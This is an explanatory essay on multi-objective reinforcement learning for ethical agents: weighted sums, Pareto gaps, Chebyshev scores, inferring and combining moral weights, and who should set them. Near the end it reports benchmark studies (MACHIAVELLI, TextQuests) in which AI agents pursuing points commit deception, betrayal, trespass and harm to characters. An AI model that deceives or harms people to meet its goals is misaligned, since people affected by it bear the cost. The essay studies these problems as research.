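A weighted sum can easily rank wrongs by severity. A designer can subtract 1,000 points for a death, 10 for a lie and 1 for an interruption, and the ethical weight multiplies all three equally, so their ratios stay the same. Getting the agent to compromise between ethics and its task is harder, and sometimes no weight produces that behaviour.

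### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a park where children play. If it drives at full speed, it gets 10 individual points and 0 ethical points. If it waits until the children have gone home, it gets 0 individual points and 10 ethical points. If it drives at walking pace, it gets 4 of each, because it misses most of its deliveries and still frightens some of the children.

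| Policy | Value (individual, ethical) | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 1 | Sum at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | (10, 0) | **10** | **10** | 10 |
| Walking pace | (4, 4) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Waiting | (0, 10) | 5 | **10** | **15** |

Walking pace is best only if it does at least as well as both of the others:

$$4 + 4w \ge 10 \quad\text{and}\quad 4 + 4w \ge 10w$$

To produce moderate behaviour, the weight would have to be at least 1.5 and at most about 0.67, which is impossible. At a weight of 0.99 the robot always drives at full speed, and at 1.01 it always waits.

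Walking pace is on the Pareto front, since neither alternative matches it on both rewards, but it is not on the convex hull, so no weight selects it. If it were worth (6, 6), any weight between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it. A weight can select a compromise between two extremes only if the compromise's shares of the best individual value and the best ethical value add up to at least 100%. Walking pace keeps 40% of each, or 80% in total. In the thesis version of the Civility Game, Regimented keeps about 21% of the difference in individual value between the other two policies and 84% of the difference in ethical value. The total is 105%, so some weights select it.

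On the chart described earlier, walking pace lies in a dent in the front. A straight line lowered from above touches the corners on either side of the dent and never reaches the bottom, so no weight selects walking pace. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for this in engineering design, and Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, made the same point about reinforcement learning. Since the ethical-optimal policy is always on the hull, the problem affects only designers who want something less strict.

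Das and Dennis also found that evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced results, even when the front has no dents. If the front is a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10), raising the weight from 0 to 1 raises the ethical value from 0 to 7.1, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.2. A weight in the middle of a designer's range may therefore produce behaviour close to one end of the front.

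In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained agents on a version of the game Deep Sea Treasure with a dented Pareto front. A submarine loses 1 point per step and finds more valuable treasure the further it travels. Ten policies are on the front. Shah and Jeewa tried 11 weights, from all the weight on time to all of it on treasure, but the agents learned only the two extreme policies. One goes to the nearest treasure, with discounted returns of 1 for treasure and −1 for time, and the other goes to the furthest, with returns of 18.61 and −8.64.

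Pareto Q-learning, which looks for many policies at once and uses no weights, found nine of the ten policies. Hypervolume, a common measure of success, is the area of the chart that the discovered policies dominate. The two extreme policies alone covered 97% of the area that all ten cover, so a designer who checked only hypervolume would not notice that every compromise was missing.

### Choosing at random between the extremes

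Defenders of the weighted sum have a good argument that it misses nothing worthwhile if the designer allows random policies. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to drive at full speed all day or wait, it averages 5 points on each reward, which is better than walking pace on both. Any probability of full speed between 40% and 60% is also better on both, so walking pace is no longer on the Pareto front.

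Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, proved quite generally that the Pareto front is convex when the agent may choose at random, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weight. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this result to defend linear weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example in which the result fails because the agent may not choose at random.

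Even with random policies, a weight cannot select the mixture the designer wants. At a weight of 1 all mixtures score the same, and at any other weight one of the extremes scores highest. Moskovitz and colleagues warned about this scalarisation fallacy.

Lu and colleagues respond by adding a further term to the reward. A bonus for unpredictability shows how such a term can help. If the robot drives at full speed with probability $p$, suppose it earns an extra

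$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The robot then drives at full speed on 73% of days at a weight of 0.9, on 50% at 1 and on 27% at 1.1. The sudden jump has become a steep slope, but only because the designer now rewards randomness for its own sake.

### Averages and single runs

For the robot that tosses a coin, every day is worth either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5). The children in the park on a full-speed day gain nothing from the robot's patience the day before.

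Deschamps and colleagues describe a similar problem for a delivery company with two large clients, A and B. The company wants to neglect neither, so it judges its trucks by the number of deliveries to whichever client gets fewer. A truck that serves only A on some runs and only B on others is fair on average. But on every run one client gets nothing, and that client may end its contract.

The disagreement comes down to whether the designer scores the average day or averages the scores of the days. If the score is the lower of the two rewards, the park robot's policies compare as follows:

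| Policy | Average value | Score of the average day | Average of the daily scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Walking pace | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** |
| Waiting | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | **5** | 0 |

The last column uses the per-episode criterion, with each day as an episode. Which column matters depends on who bears the results. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a commuter with a patient. The commuter can accept an occasional slow drive to work if driving is usually quick. The patient has to live with one outcome of treatment, and good results for other patients don't make up for a bad one. By the same reasoning, averages are a fair guide to a robot's noise if the same neighbours hear it all year, but not to injuries to different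 people.

Tossing the coin more often makes each day more moderate. If the robot crosses the park 100 times a day and tosses a coin before each crossing, it earns between 4 and 6 points on each reward on about 96% of days. This is an improvement if the harm builds up over a day, but it does not help a child who is frightened by a single fast crossing.

### Whether an agent may randomise over moral conduct

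Deschamps and colleagues warn that random policies can be ethically questionable, or impossible to use, where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment. Ding and colleagues leave random policies out of their study because they may be unacceptable in some applications. Neither paper argues at length that randomness can be a problem, though this is not obvious.

Drawing lots seems fair when two patients have equal claims to one donated kidney, because either choice would be permissible and the lottery only settles which patient benefits. The robot's coin toss, however, decides whether it treats children badly. If driving at full speed among them is seriously wrong, a robot that tosses a coin does wrong on half of all days, and the designer should forbid full speed altogether.

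If full speed is only inconsiderate, the case for the coin toss is stronger, because it averages 5 ethical points and walking pace averages 4. If the points measure harm correctly, a designer who insists on moderate behaviour every day accepts more harm over the year.

Somebody who still prefers walking pace probably thinks the points leave something out, such as the value of a robot whose behaviour children can predict. The designer can then correct the ethical reward, as with the context-dependent reasons discussed earlier. If walking pace deserved 7 ethical points instead of 4, any weight between about 0.86 and 1.33 would make the robot choose it, and no coin toss would beat it on both rewards. This correction is reasonable if the designer has independent grounds for the 7, but a designer who raises the number only to get the desired policy has chosen the policy by hand.

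### Scores that reach the middle

A designer can also stop adding the rewards. Chebyshev scalarisation (some authors spell it Tchebycheff) measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best value available on each reward. In the park the ideal is (10, 10), and the robot chooses the policy with the smallest

$$\max\big(10 - V_0,\; w\,(10 - V_e)\big)$$

Only the worse of the two shortfalls counts, so doing very well on one reward cannot make up for doing badly on the other. At a weight of 1, walking pace has a distance of 6 and both extremes have a distance of 10. The agent chooses walking pace at any weight between 0.6 and about 1.67.

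Taking the lower of the two rewards, as in the table above, gives the same ranking in this example at a weight of 1. Another option is a concave utility, such as the square root, under which each further point counts for less than the one before. If the robot adds the square roots of its rewards, walking pace scores 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme scores about 3.16. Ding and colleagues mention that researchers already use non-linear scores for fairness between several users. One of these, Nash social welfare, is based on multiplying the users' values. Multiplying the robot's two rewards in the same way would give 16 for walking pace and 0 for each extreme.

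The Chebyshev distance can select policies deeper in a dent than the sum of square roots can. If walking pace were worth only (1, 1), the sum of square roots would not select it at any weight, but the Chebyshev distance still would at a weight of 1, because walking pace would be 9 points from the ideal and the alternatives 10. Qiu and colleagues prove that the Chebyshev method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, with or without randomness. However, it can also select a policy that is not Pareto-optimal. Policies worth (4, 4) and (4, 5) are both 6 points from the ideal, so the robot may pick the first although the second is plainly better. Qiu and colleagues show that a smoothed version of the method handles such cases better.

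If the designer applies these scores to averages and allows randomness, none of them rules out the coin toss. The coin toss is then 5 points from the ideal, closer than walking pace, which is 6 points away. To get a robot that is moderate every day, the designer has to score each day separately or forbid random choices.

### What the other scores cost

The Chebyshev method needs an ideal point, which a designer rarely knows in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources, therefore uses an estimate that moves as the agent learns. A bad estimate can change what the agent chooses. If the park robot's estimate wrongly put the highest possible individual score at 20 points, its distances at a weight of 1 would be 10 for full speed, 16 for walking pace and 20 for waiting, so it would drive at full speed. Tercan and Prabhu add that the method does not make it easier for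 people to express what they want.

Training is also less stable because the distance depends on whichever shortfall is larger, so a small change in the policy can abruptly switch which reward the agent is trying to improve. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that this often makes deep reinforcement learning unstable. Their method uses a smoother approximation when the objectives conflict and a sharper one when they agree.

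A more basic drawback is that an agent with a non-linear score has to keep a record of its past rewards, as the per-episode agents in Craftax do. A truck that has made three deliveries to A and none to B should go to B next, even if the road looks the same as it did in the morning. If each client can receive up to 10 deliveries, there are 121 possible pairs of totals, and a learner that uses a table needs up to 121 times as many entries.

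Non-linear scores can also turn small errors into large losses. In an example by Ding and colleagues, an agent's utility equals its second reward, minus 100 if its first reward falls below a threshold. One action gives rewards of (10, 5) and another gives (8.5, 6). With a threshold of 8.8 (the published formula has 0.88, apparently a misprint), the second action is worth −94. An agent that overestimates the 8.5 by half a point would value that action at 6 and choose it over the first, which is worth 5. Under a weighted sum, an error this small could lower the agent's total only slightly.

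The same team tested how well an agent learns a compromise of this kind. In their game Space Traders, a ship flies from planet A to planet B and must return as fast as possible with at least an 88% chance of success. The best policy is to take the direct route out, which fails one time in ten, and the safer, indirect route back. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this policy is not on the convex hull, so no weighted sum can select it.

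The non-linear agent rarely learned the best policy either, finding it in only one of 20 runs. When Ding and colleagues reduced the noise in its estimates, it learned the same inferior policy in all 20. An agent that reaches planet B has lost nothing so far, so its past rewards don't reflect the risk it took to get there. It then takes the direct route home as well. Because flying direct both ways would be too risky, it learns to take the slow route out. When the team subtracted a point for every failed flight, the agent found the best policy in all 20 runs, but this stopped working after they added one more stop to the journey. A score that ranks the right compromise highest is therefore of little use unless the learning algorithm can find that compromise.

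### How common the gaps are

No published study appears to have counted how often realistic tasks contain good compromises that no weight can select. The research from 2025 and 2026 provides only suggestive evidence, and it concerns engineering and games rather than moral behaviour.

Some research suggests the gaps are common. *Divide and Learn* (2026) calls them common when designing computer hardware and software together for four objectives, and uses the Chebyshev method for that problem. But it gets strong results from a plain weighted sum on routing and packing problems. *GraphAllocBench* found a smoothed Chebyshev method the most reliable on highly non-convex Pareto fronts.

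Other results favour the weighted sum. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent controlling a simulated running robot reached a utility of about 7,690 with linear weights and 6,330 with a smoothed Chebyshev score. The policies trained with linear weights also covered more of the chart. Shah and Jeewa got a similar result in Four-Room, a grid world where an agent collects three kinds of object. Across 64 combinations of weights, the linear sum found 12 good policies and the Chebyshev method found 9, according to their table (their text gives 14 and 11). The true front of that game is unknown, so it is unclear how many compromises both methods missed.

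There is also a reason to expect fewer gaps in tasks with many different decisions. Suppose the park robot makes ten crossings a day and can tell how many children are nearby. Rushing a crossing always earns 1 individual point, but it subtracts 0.1 ethical points at the quietest crossing, 0.3 at the next, and so on up to 1.9 at the busiest. Rushing everywhere is still worth (10, 0) and waiting everywhere (0, 10). The robot now rushes only where the individual point outweighs the weighted harm:

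| Weight | Crossings it rushes | Value (individual, ethical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | (7, 5.1) |
| 1 | 5 | (5, 7.5) |
| 1.5 | 3 | (3, 9.1) |

This robot is moderate every day, without tossing a coin or remembering its past rewards, and its behaviour changes gradually with the weight. It still chooses an extreme at each crossing, either rushing or waiting, but it rushes where that does the least harm. A fixed weight can produce this behaviour only if the robot can tell the crossings apart and the ethical reward reflects the difference between them.

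## Who sets the weight, and in what units

An ethical weight is an exchange rate that sets how many individual points one ethical point is worth. Ignoring discounting, a weight of 0.71 in the first version of the Civility Game and 7.1 in the thesis version both make using the bin worth 7.1 steps of the journey. The weights differ because the ethical rewards are on different scales, but they reflect the same judgement about how far the agent should go out of its way.

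The statement "ethics matters seven times as much as the task" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how much ethics is being compared with how much of the task, just as a price of 2 for petrol means nothing without a currency and a volume. People often read a weight on ethics this way, as a measure of importance.

A designer can choose the rate, compute it from the behaviour they require, or infer it from people's answers. Designers usually choose it, which is easier to do well in concrete units. For example, someone who would let a robot arrive five minutes late, but not ten, to avoid frightening a child has set the rate between five and ten minutes per frightened child. Designers often adjust the rate until the agent behaves acceptably, so they are judging its behaviour in the situations they happened to test rather than the rate itself.

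### Computing weights from a ranking

The Spanish group's method for one moral value computes a weight from the requirement that ethics come first, so the designer doesn't have to supply an exchange rate. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several values. The designer supplies a ranking of the values, which the method assumes a society already shares. The ranking includes the agent's own task as the value of achievement, which is not allowed to come first.

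The algorithm computes the part of the convex hull that positive weights can reach and picks the policy that is best under the ranking. If that policy has values $V^*$, the algorithm then looks for weights that solve

$$\min_w \; w \cdot V^* \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \cdot V^* \ge w \cdot V^{\pi} + \varepsilon, \quad w_i > 0, \quad w_a = 1$$

for every other policy π on that part of the hull. Here $w_a$ is the weight on achievement and ε is a small margin. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the limits are weighted sums.

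The paper illustrates the ranking with a choice between four actions. Value 3 comes first, then value 1, then value 2:

| Action | Rewards for values 1, 2 and 3 | Place in the ranking | Sum at weights (3, 1, 4) | Sum at weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4, −1) | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| B | (1, −2, 8) | 2 | 33 | 7 |
| C | (4, 3, 8) | 1 | **47** | **15** |
| D | (5, 3, 2) | 3 | 26 | 10 |

The method's weights only have to make the right action come out best, so they need not resemble the ranking. The paper's solution, (3, 1, 4), does resemble it, but equal weights also select action C.

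The paper's main example shows how misleading the weights can be. A car has to cross a small road grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy areas. It gets 14 points for arriving and loses 1 at every other step, and hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bump subtracts 10 from safety or comfort. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third. The best policy under this ranking is worth 6 on achievement and loses nothing on the other two values. A car that cared only about achievement would get 10, but would lose 20 points on one of the other values and 7.5 on the other. (The paper is inconsistent about which loss belongs to which.)

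The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With these weights, an agent using ordinary Q-learning learned the right policy. Safety has the smallest weight even though it is the highest-ranked value. Similarly, in the merchant example of Neufeld and colleagues, the less important norm had the larger punishment.

The order of the last two weights is probably an accident. The group wanted the smallest weights that work, but the best policy scores 0 on safety and comfort, so those two weights don't affect its weighted sum, which is 6. Setting both to 100 would solve the linear program equally well.

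Suppose the road changed, and roadworks forced the car to choose between hitting a bump and hitting a pedestrian. If the weights are in the order the paper defines, hitting the bump would subtract 7.5 points and hitting the pedestrian 5.5, so the car would hit the pedestrian. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the environment for which the designer computed the weights. But anyone who reused the weights in another environment would be giving more weight to avoiding bumps than to avoiding pedestrians.

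In the journal version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the car's behaviour depends on how the values are ranked. In the 2023 version of the task, swapping the top two values, safety and comfort, would not change the behaviour, because one policy is best on both. The order matters there only if achievement moves above safety or comfort.

A new ranking is cheap to apply, because the hull already contains the best policy for every possible ranking. Computing the hull in the first place is expensive. The group measured this in WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each objective. With seven squares per dimension, the average times were:

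| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each new objective multiplies the number of states by seven, but adding the last one multiplied the running time by about 25. Choosing the policy and solving the linear program took about a hundredth of a second even with seven objectives. Almost every grid with more than seven objectives took over ten hours.

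*Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) outlines an approximate method that avoids computing the hull, though so far only for a single ethical reward. The method trains a reference policy that gives ethics strict priority, then searches for roughly the smallest weight at which agents learn to behave as ethically as that policy. The paper reports promising results, without figures, in the Ethical Gathering Game with five agents that each see only part of a full-sized map. The exact method had handled two agents on a three-by-four grid.

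### Inferring weights from answers

A designer who wants a compromise between values needs more than a ranking. People who cannot state an exchange rate between values may still be able to say which of two runs they prefer, and a program can infer the weights from their answers.

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, did this in two stages. The program first watches several experts and learns a separate reward for what each seems to be trying to do. It then trains an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards, and from time to time it shows somebody two of the agent's runs and asks which is better. It never commits itself to one set of weights. It keeps a probability for every possible set and updates the probabilities after each answer. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of two runs, the method assumes that a person with weights $w$ prefers A with probability

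$$\frac{e^{w \cdot r(A)}}{e^{w \cdot r(A)} + e^{w \cdot r(B)}}$$

so a person usually picks the run with the higher sum but sometimes makes a mistake, especially when the sums are close.

Suppose a person's ethical weight is either 0.5 or 2, and both are equally likely at first. Run A earns 1 more ethical point than run B and 1 fewer individual point. A person with a weight of 2 would pick A 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.5 would pick it 38% of the time. If the person picks A, the probability that their weight is 2 rises to 66%, and if they give the same answer again, it rises to 79%. The agent trains on the average weight, which increases from 1.25 to 1.49 after the first answer.

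Units also matter. If the same rewards were ten times as large, the formula would imply that the person almost never makes mistakes, and one answer would raise the probability from 50% to 99%. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned reward by the average total reward that its expert's policy achieves. This makes the scales similar, but it assumes that one expert's typical performance can reasonably be compared with another's.

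The tests of MORAL used two grid worlds and simulated answers. In Emergency, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people and operate a fire extinguisher. The simulated expert always preferred the run that saved more people and considered firefighting only to break ties, so rescue had strict priority. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An earlier method that learns a single reward from comparisons needed 1,000 questions to save 5.62 people, and its agent spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison gives MORAL an advantage, because MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of rescues and the reward for firefighting.

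In Delivery, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it broke any vase it stepped on. The agent mostly matched whatever ratio of these three activities the simulated expert wanted, such as 3:1:1. In another test, the agent had only the rewards learned from two experts who had both avoided the vases, and the respondent always preferred the run that broke more of them. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the weights could not be negative and neither reward favoured breakage. Answers about weights can only shift the balance between the rewards the agent already has. This protects against a malicious respondent if all the rewards are safe, but honest answers also cannot repair a reward that leaves something out.

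Random answers did more damage. When one in ten was random, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the ratio the expert wanted. Peschl and colleagues did not test real people, who are unlikely to answer more consistently than that.

### One set of weights or several

MORAL can learn from experts who disagree, but a single person's answers settle the balance between them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead look for groups of people with similar priorities and learn a set of weights for each group. They ask each person questions such as which of two runs is safer and which they prefer overall. The answers about safety help the program learn a safety reward that everyone shares, and the overall preferences determine each group's weights.

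The method was tested on a firefighting task and on the car task with safety, comfort and achievement. In the firefighting task, 15 simulated people had five different sets of weights. The program usually sorted them into four groups, whose weights matched 97% of the people's overall preferences in comparisons that were not in its initial data. In the car task, 28 people had 14 sets of weights. The program found four to six groups, and agreement was 91%.

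These results are weaker evidence about real people than they look, because every simulated person judged by a weighted sum. Somebody who gave safety strict priority, or who would accept one bump per trip but not two, might not fit any set of weights. The learned comfort reward also agreed with only about 75% of the people's judgements of comfort, so it is hard to say what a weight on that reward measures.

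Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the weights as the "relative importance" of each value, but the questions about safety do not set a unit for measuring it. Two people can agree about which of any two runs is safer and disagree about how much safer it is. If the program uses the same safety reward for both, the difference between their weights may partly reflect that disagreement.

When several groups share a robot, somebody has to decide which policy it should follow. The designer could average the groups' weights, but the result depends on the units. Suppose one group would accept a delay of 1 minute to avoid a near miss with a pedestrian and another would accept 9 minutes. The average is 5 minutes per near miss. If the designer instead measures the weights in near misses per minute, they are 1 and 1/9, and their average is equivalent to 1.8 minutes per near miss. If the designer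 first scales each group's weights on delay and near misses to add up to 1, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, the average is equivalent to about 2.3 minutes. All three procedures treat the groups equally, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

### Weights for rival moral theories

Uncertainty about which moral theory is correct makes the problem of units worse. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) consider an agent whose designer assigns a credence (a degree of belief) to each of several theories. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results. This weighted sum works only if the theories' rewards are on the same scale.

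Their example is the trolley problem. The agent can pull a switch, which harms one person, or do nothing, which lets the trolley harm $X$ people. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology, in this simple version, counts only harm that the agent causes:

| Theory | Pull the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −$X$ |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |

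The last row multiplies deontology's numbers by ten but represents the same preferences. Suppose five people are on the track and the designer gives utilitarianism and deontology a credence of 50% each. With the ordinary version of deontology, pulling the switch is worth −1 and doing nothing −2.5, so the agent pulls the switch. With the boosted version, the values are −5.5 and −2.5, so it does nothing. No moral fact decides which version is right, because a utilitarian's count of people harmed and a deontologist's measure of wrongdoing have no common unit.

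Ecoffet and Lehman respond with a principle they call proportional say: a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. One way to achieve this, called variance voting, subtracts a theory's average score for the available actions and divides by how much its scores typically vary. The agent takes the action $a$ with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i \, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

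where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i$ is its estimate of the total value of an action, $\mu_i$ is its average over the actions and $\sigma_i$ is its typical spread over the situations the agent meets.

If the agent faces a single choice of this kind and $X$ is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the spread is about 2.6 for utilitarianism, 0.5 for deontology and 5 for boosted deontology. Dividing by the spread makes the two versions of deontology identical, so the choice of units no longer affects the decision. The number of people on the track still does. At equal credences, the agent pulls the switch if $(X-1)/2.6$ is greater than 2, or when there are more than about six people on the track.

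The disadvantage is that adding an option that would never be chosen can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. An agent following either theory alone would never choose it, but it spreads out the utilitarian scores far more than the deontological ones. By the same calculation, the agent would now pull the switch only to save more than about 32 people. In their experiments, too, adding the doomsday action made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously pulled the switch.

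The other method, Nash voting, avoids this problem in their test. Each theory is represented by a separate learning program, which has a fixed budget of votes to spend during an episode and can vote for or against any action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory, then takes the action with the highest total. The programs learn by competing with each other.

Nash voting has different faults. In a single trolley problem, each program puts its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether two people are in danger or ten. With two problems in a row, the programs save some votes for later, and the stakes begin to matter. Nash voting also rarely produces a compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman put two people on the side track and add a third option, pushing a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. Pushing the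 man is best under utilitarianism, doing nothing is best under deontology, and pulling the switch is second best under both. Nash voting practically never selects the switch, while variance voting does when the credences are close. Training with Nash voting was also often unstable.

Some fault of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a voting rule without randomness cannot meet two reasonable conditions unless one voter always decides the result. The rule must never pick an option when every voter prefers another, and adding an irrelevant option must not change the choice between the others. Random rules have a worse problem. If the agent picks a theory at random for each decision, in proportion to credence, a theory that favours a disaster and has a credence of 0.1% has about a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 decisions.

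Once the spreads have settled, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum with a weight of $C_i/\sigma_i$ on each theory. It replaces an arbitrary exchange rate between theories with a rule for setting one, and choosing that rule is a moral choice. A utilitarian could object that far more is at stake in some situations under utilitarianism than under rival theories, and that dividing by the spread removes this difference. Ecoffet and Lehman mention the alternative of asking experts what the agent should do in particular cases and inferring a common scale from their answers, much as MORAL infers weights.

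Other researchers avoid fixing a scale in advance. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) use a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for checking whether a decision would still seem defensible in hindsight for each way things might turn out. They apply it to deciding whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

### Who should decide

All these methods need someone to make a moral judgement, whether it is a ranking, a set of answers or a list of credences. Mayoral-Macau argues that this should not be the agent's owner, because alignment should not be left to individual choice. Methods that keep the objectives separate usually require whoever runs the learning algorithm to set the priorities, whereas ethical embedding gives the decision to the designer of the environment. Mayoral-Macau calls the resulting environments non-manipulable,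 because every agent trained in them should behave as the designer intended.

Owners can have an incentive to choose a low weight, which is a good reason to keep the decision away from them. A delivery company, for example, benefits when its robots hurry, while the people on the pavement bear the risk. For much the same reason, societies do not let drivers set their own speeding fines.

However, the designer controls the outcome only if the owner trains the agent on the reward as it stands. An owner who can copy the environment can delete the ethical reward, and even one who can only add a private bonus may need only a small one to change which policy is best. In the thesis version of the Civility Game with a weight of 7.1, an owner who made the travel rewards 2% larger would raise the threshold to 7.14 and make the Regimented policy best. To guard against such changes, the designer needs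 a weight much larger than the minimum and some way of checking how owners train their agents.

Letting the designer decide also doesn't show that the designer is entitled to. The designer may be a company with its own interests. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that even a system perfectly aligned with the organisation that operates it can cause bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. It proposes aligning the institutions as well as the systems. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices. By that standard, a designer who has proved that every agent will follow a ranking still has to justify the ranking to the people it affects.

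For some values, the user should set the weight. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* notes that people rank moral values differently, and that the same person may rank them differently in summer and winter, depending on the cost of heating and how well they tolerate the cold. A single weight set by the designer would override these differences without good reason, since a household that prefers a cooler room to a higher bill mostly affects itself.

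This suggests dividing the decision by who bears the loss. A passenger with a bad back could set the rate between comfort and speed, while a public body could set the rate between speed and pedestrian safety. The division is harder when one action affects several groups. AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a self-driving car that meets a dog on the road and can swerve towards another car, hit a roadside barrier or injure the dog. The passengers, the other car's owner and the dog's owner might each rank these options differently. The article proposes building the affected people's value rankings into the car's design, along with rules for when the car should hand over control. That gives more people a say than leaving the choice to an owner or a designer, but somebody still has to choose a rule for combining conflicting rankings.

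## Evidence from text games and language models

In most of the experiments so far, the designer wrote the ethical reward for a small world, where a program could reliably detect whether the agent had killed a cow or crossed a lawn. This is rarely possible in larger environments. Whether a sentence is a lie or a joke depends on the story around it, so the designer usually has to train a model to classify it. That model makes mistakes, and the ethical weight multiplies its errors along with its correct classifications.

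### Labelled choices in text games

The best-known test of this kind is MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene, picks one of several actions and earns points for reaching goals. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes. Labels mark thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing and deception, as well as power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

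Some goals conflict with good conduct. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) mentions an achievement that requires the player to be very mean to a child and points out that a detective may have to trespass to solve a case. An agent therefore can't collect every achievement without committing violations.

Pan's team gave one agent an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores how immoral each available action is. During training, the agent subtracted a fixed penalty from its estimate of an action's value if that action's score was above a limit. This penalty is close to a fixed weight on a learned ethical reward.

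The agent with the conscience did better than an ordinary agent on ten kinds of violation and worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* suggests a reason for the deception result. The benchmark counts white lies and omissions as deception, but the conscience's training examples don't clearly label them as wrong. If this is right, a larger penalty would not have helped, because the agent is penalized only for lies that the conscience detects.

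Pan's team also tested GPT-4 with an instruction to play as a good and moral person. With the instruction, GPT-4 did slightly worse on deception and better on everything else. It behaved best when also instructed not to care about achievements.

Later language models differ widely in how much harm they do in such games. *TextQuests* (2025) tested 20 models on 25 text games. Without clues, GPT-5 made the most progress, at 37.8%, with a harm score of 17.2. Kimi K2 reached 10.5% with a harm score of 8.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 11.7% with a harm score of 22.8. The test did not vary a weight on ethics, so it shows only that models can make similar progress with very different amounts of harm.

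### Blending at the moment of choice

A designer can also leave the trained agent as it is and change how it picks its actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained one agent to maximise points in each of ten MACHIAVELLI games. They then used other games to train a classifier for each kind of violation, which estimates whether an action involves, for example, killing or deception. When the agent reaches a scene, it chooses action $a$ with probability

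$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The first probability on the right is higher for actions that the agent estimates will earn more points, and the second is higher for actions that the classifier rates as less likely to be violations. At α = 0 only the agent's training counts, and at α = 1 only the classifier does.

Suppose the player can shoot a villain or grab his rifle. The trained agent gives shooting a probability of 90%, and the classifier for killing gives it 10%. The blended agent shoots 74% of the time at α = 0.2, 50% at α = 0.5 and 26% at α = 0.8.

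An ethical weight, as discussed so far, changes the reward that the agent learns from, so the agent can plan ahead to avoid violations. The number α is different because blending changes only the current choice of an agent that has learned nothing about ethics. Blending also mixes probabilities instead of adding rewards, so the chance of shooting falls steadily as α rises. Because the formula itself prevents a sudden switch, the lack of one here is not evidence against the steps that occur with a weighted sum.

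Blending also can't rule out any action the trained agent might take unless α is 1. In each scene, the blended agent in effect follows the classifier with probability α and its training otherwise. If its training makes it certain to shoot, it still shoots at least 20% of the time at α = 0.8.

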